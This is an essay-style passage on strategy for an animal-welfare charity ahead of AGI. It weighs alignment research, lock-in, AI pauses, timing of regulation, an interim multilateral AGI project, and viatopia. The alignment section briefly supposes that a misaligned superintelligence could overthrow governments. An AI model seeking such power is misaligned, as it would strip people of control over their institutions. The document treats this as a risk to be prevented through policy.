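An intervention with a low chance of success can still be worth choosing if its payoff is large enough. One advocate roughly estimated that lobbying for animal-friendly AI is 100 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as conventional animal advocacy. Even a 17% chance of a hundredfold gain would be excellent, but the multiplier is as much of a guess as the five probabilities. In the charity's decision table, specifications would no longer rank first at the second set of probabilities if their payoffs were only about 22% lower.

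### Alignment research and the prevention of lock-in

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. A specification is of little use without this research, because the model might not follow it. The research could also protect many institutions at once, because a misaligned superintelligence could overthrow both the food agency and the government it belongs to.

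AI alignment wouldn't automatically benefit animals, since an AI that perfectly obeyed a meat company would help it produce meat. Some advocates therefore want to support the kinds of alignment that seem best for animals. An AI that acted on what people would want after careful thought might treat animals better than one trained to say whatever its raters liked. The objection is that developers will use whichever method works, so advocates may have little influence over the choice. For the charity, alignment research is more a way to protect its other projects than to help hens directly.

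Preventing lock-in means stopping bad rules from becoming permanent. Vaintrob and West rate this among the most promising areas for further research, but they knew of no concrete project ready for large amounts of funding. A charity doing this work would probably watch for drafts of treaties, constitutions or AI instructions and object to clauses such as a permanent right to continue traditional farming. It might need to act within weeks of a draft appearing.

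Goldstein and Salib think defending liberal democracy's checks on power may be the best protection against lock-in. They point out that Finnveden and colleagues' argument for lock-in depends on a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed, and they expect liberal democracy to stop one from emerging. Their argument is persuasive if AGI arrives slowly enough for courts and legislatures to respond, but if a single project develops it within weeks, these checks would have to be in place already.

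### Keeping the ability to change course

Flexible capacity has the broadest appeal because a charity can build it without forecasting how institutions will change. This capacity could include researchers who understand both AI and animal welfare, savings that the charity can spend quickly, and good relations with AI companies. Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animals, planned a wargame to see how different projects might turn out after AGI. A wargame like this could show that a plan depends on a particular ministry or company before anyone spends much money on it.

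Capacity can be less flexible than it looks, because staff who have spent ten years on farmed animals may be slow to notice that farms are disappearing. Vaintrob and West expect some technology to replace farmed animals much as tractors replaced oxen, and they think any animals that remain in a transformed world are more likely to be wild ones that people keep for sentimental reasons. A charity that wants to help animals after AGI might therefore hire someone who knows about wild animal welfare.

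Building a movement is also slow, and Vaintrob and West don't recommend mass movement building around AI and animals. Some advocates have proposed a fund that waits until the future is clearer, but nobody knows which event should trigger the spending. Research is quicker and cheaper, and a few months of it might turn up better projects, since people have spent less than a month on many of the current ideas. But research could go on indefinitely because it always seems too early to choose, so setting a date for a decision would help.

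### Pausing AI while governments can still act

Unlike the projects discussed so far, a pause in AI development would try to improve the odds that institutions survive. The decision table can't value this properly because its payoffs measure only what a charity can change in each future, not which future is best.

Some people want to pause once AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues against waiting. Human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would lobby hard to continue. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up research into more powerful AI, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. And if one person in a garage could do work that once needed a team of PhDs, secret projects would be much harder for inspectors to catch.

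Finally, Dickens argues that it is risky to wait until a technology has transformed society, perhaps beyond recognition, before carrying out a plan made for the old society. A pause needs governments that can inspect data centres, punish companies and keep agreements with one another. They can do these things now, but may not be able to after AGI.

He also gives a strong counterargument, which is that the public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking jobs, anger might make a pause easier to achieve than it is today. Governments could then have more support but less control. The best case for Dickens's side would be a wave of job losses before human-level AI, because people would be angry while governments still had most of their power.

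Proposals differ in how much AI development they would stop. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The economics blog Noahpinion describes a milder idea, "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. The main dispute about pacing is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI. Pacing could help institutions even if it never stopped progress, because a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would be less far behind.

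One objection to a ban is that its effect is temporary. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends assuming that other leading models are at most a few months behind the best one and open-source models less than a year behind. If so, stopping a single company for a year would leave the food agency facing much the same AI from another supplier. A pause would have to cover every leading developer and last for years to help the agency reach its ruling in year eight.

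Delaying AGI would help animals mainly by giving advocates time to make good plans for the world after it, which they don't yet have. But a superintelligence that arrives later might not treat animals any better, and an international pause is probably harder to achieve than a change to one company's specification. A small animal charity would add little to the push for a pause unless it had unusual influence with legislators.

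### Should governments wait to regulate?

Dean Ball shares Dickens's premise that AGI will transform government but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he argued for waiting. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026, he announced that he would build a policy team at OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

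Ball expects that "the entire nature of government will change because of AGI". He considers today's institutions old and slow to respond, and asks why anyone would work hard to extend them over a technology that will change how we govern. He would rather see which new kinds of institution become possible. He imagines AI doing most of the technical work of government, leaving the political decisions to a much smaller state. For comparison, the American federal government once had about 1,000 employees.

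Ball's second argument is that early rules are hard to undo. Open-source AI might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, or it might be terrible, and a law passed now could settle the question before anyone knows the answer. It is also uncertain how the technology will develop. Future models might learn on the job by reading from an enormous temporary memory or by permanently changing themselves, and Ball thinks the second kind would need very different rules. He also worries that teachers' unions and other groups threatened by AI would turn a safety regulator into a tool for protecting jobs.

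Ball does support early government action where the threat is well defined. Quantum computers, for example, will be able to break today's encryption, so governments are already adopting replacements. Wiblin's summary of the interview also lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. In 2024, Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. A year later, he supported its successor, SB 53, partly because new reasoning models had convinced him that AI was advancing quickly.

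In the interview, Wiblin replied that a government that waits until the danger is clear may not have enough time to build what it needs. Passing a rule early also lets officials see how it works and improve it. The technology may never settle. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) similarly argues for acting before another warning shot.

Waiting to pass a law risks losing the chance, because governments may not be able to act later. Suppose a law written now has a 40% chance of suiting the technology, and does 10 units of good if it fits and 3 units of harm if it doesn't. The expected value of acting now is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. A law written later has an 80% chance of fitting, so it would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, but only if the government can still enforce it. With these numbers, waiting is better if the chance that the government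 can still enforce the law is above about 30%. Ball's advice can therefore be right even for someone who thinks governments will probably lose their power. But the example leaves out harm done during the wait, and a catastrophe in those years could easily reverse the result.

A government can also protect its ability to act while it waits. If a modest law on inspections and reporting reduced the payoff by 0.5 units but raised the chance of keeping that ability from 30% to 60%, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 7.4 − 0.5, or about 3.9. Amodei (2026) describes a similar approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that safety advocates, including his company Anthropic, have focused on measures such as transparency laws that keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction. He admits that these measures aren't enough and notes that AI can change enormously in the several years Congress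 may take to act.

Events in June 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and that Anthropic withdrew them from the public worldwide because it couldn't block only foreign users. So a government could still make a leading AI company take its best products off the market. But that power is of limited use if officials don't know when to use it, and Bailey (2026) argues in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that American officials couldn't reliably measure the danger, hadn't settled how to respond to it and lacked a body set up for either job.

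Ball's proposal might fill part of that gap. He suggests that government-chartered private bodies supervise AI companies, much as bank supervisors warn banks about risky practices that aren't yet illegal. A bill proposed in Congress in June 2026 would require leading developers to hire licensed private auditors. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, but the draft didn't seem to require the company to follow their advice. Such auditors could build expertise that a later government could use, whatever form it took, but they would still need a state that could punish companies for ignoring them.

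### An interim government for AGI

If AGI is going to change government, people could plan the new institutions in advance. Forethought recommends organising the first AGI project, in case it becomes a world government, as an explicitly temporary arrangement under a coalition of democratic countries, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. People would then design the permanent arrangement with more experience and with help from AI.

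Forethought prefers a government project to a private one because companies have never had to govern whole societies, and a chief executive could become a dictator. It also expects the government to take over a private project eventually, probably hastily and without involving other countries. A project run by several governments is safer than one run by a single government, because the others can object if one becomes authoritarian.

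Including every country would be fairer, but Forethought doubts that the United States would give up so much power. It also thinks most of the benefit comes from moving away from rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a project that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a weak one for leaving out most of humanity, because the people left out would still have no vote on their own future.

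The voting rules would also have to account for AI. If each person had a vote, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, small countries would have far more power per person than large ones. Forethought therefore suggests weighted votes that don't change when populations grow. It acknowledges that the weights could become very unfair over time, which is another reason for an expiry date.

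Its precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40%. So a dominant country can accept a smaller share of the votes when a temporary arrangement ends.

However, the United States had good reason to compromise over satellites because it needed other countries as customers and partners. A coalition with superintelligence might not need anyone else. Temporary arrangements can also last. West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional constitution until reunification, and it is still Germany's constitution. That turned out well, but it might not for an AGI project. If the members couldn't agree on a replacement and the old board kept its powers in the meantime, whoever controlled the board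 would benefit from stalling.

Countries outside the project would have reason to fear it, and might steal its models, rush to build their own, or attack. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the benefits of AGI with them and giving credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Outsiders would find it hard to trust a promise from a project that could later disarm everyone, so they would probably want something they could check, such as access to the instructions given to its military AI.

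These recommendations address only the risk that the project becomes a world government, and Forethought doesn't claim they are best overall. A multilateral project might be slower or less secure, for example. Forethought also notes that animals would have no representation under either a democratic coalition or a global democracy. An animal charity could ask the founders to leave permanent farming rules out of the interim agreement and to put animals on the agenda for the renegotiation.

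### Viatopia and the long reflection

Two broader proposals also aim for a good intermediate stage instead of a final design. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a state of society from which people are well placed to reach a wonderful future. It would include material abundance, little risk of catastrophe and good collective decision-making. He formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Ord and MacAskill have both proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending centuries on this.

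Goldstein and Salib worry that both ideas sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. They object to viatopia's 50% threshold with an example in which only a coup could produce a viatopia, although a liberal path has far higher expected value. They aren't sure which path a supporter of viatopia should choose. A supporter could answer that 50% merely defines the word and that people should still take the path with the highest expected value, but then the threshold doesn't help anyone choose.

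Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because free societies keep growing, and growth changes everything that people are supposed to be reflecting on. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. To keep society unchanged for that long, someone would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. If the reflection only means free debate within a changing society, they think liberal countries have been doing it for centuries.

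AI might do the reflecting instead, and fit millions of years of thought into an hour. People would then have to decide whether to follow its conclusions. Forcing society to follow them would be illiberal. If the AI could only argue for its views like anyone else, it might fail to persuade people of anything they found strange.

The growth objection doesn't apply if a society lets its economy grow and forbids only a few irreversible steps, such as permanent constitutions or claims to other star systems. But an institution strong enough to enforce even that short list for centuries, against anyone who wanted to move first, would itself be very hard to remove.
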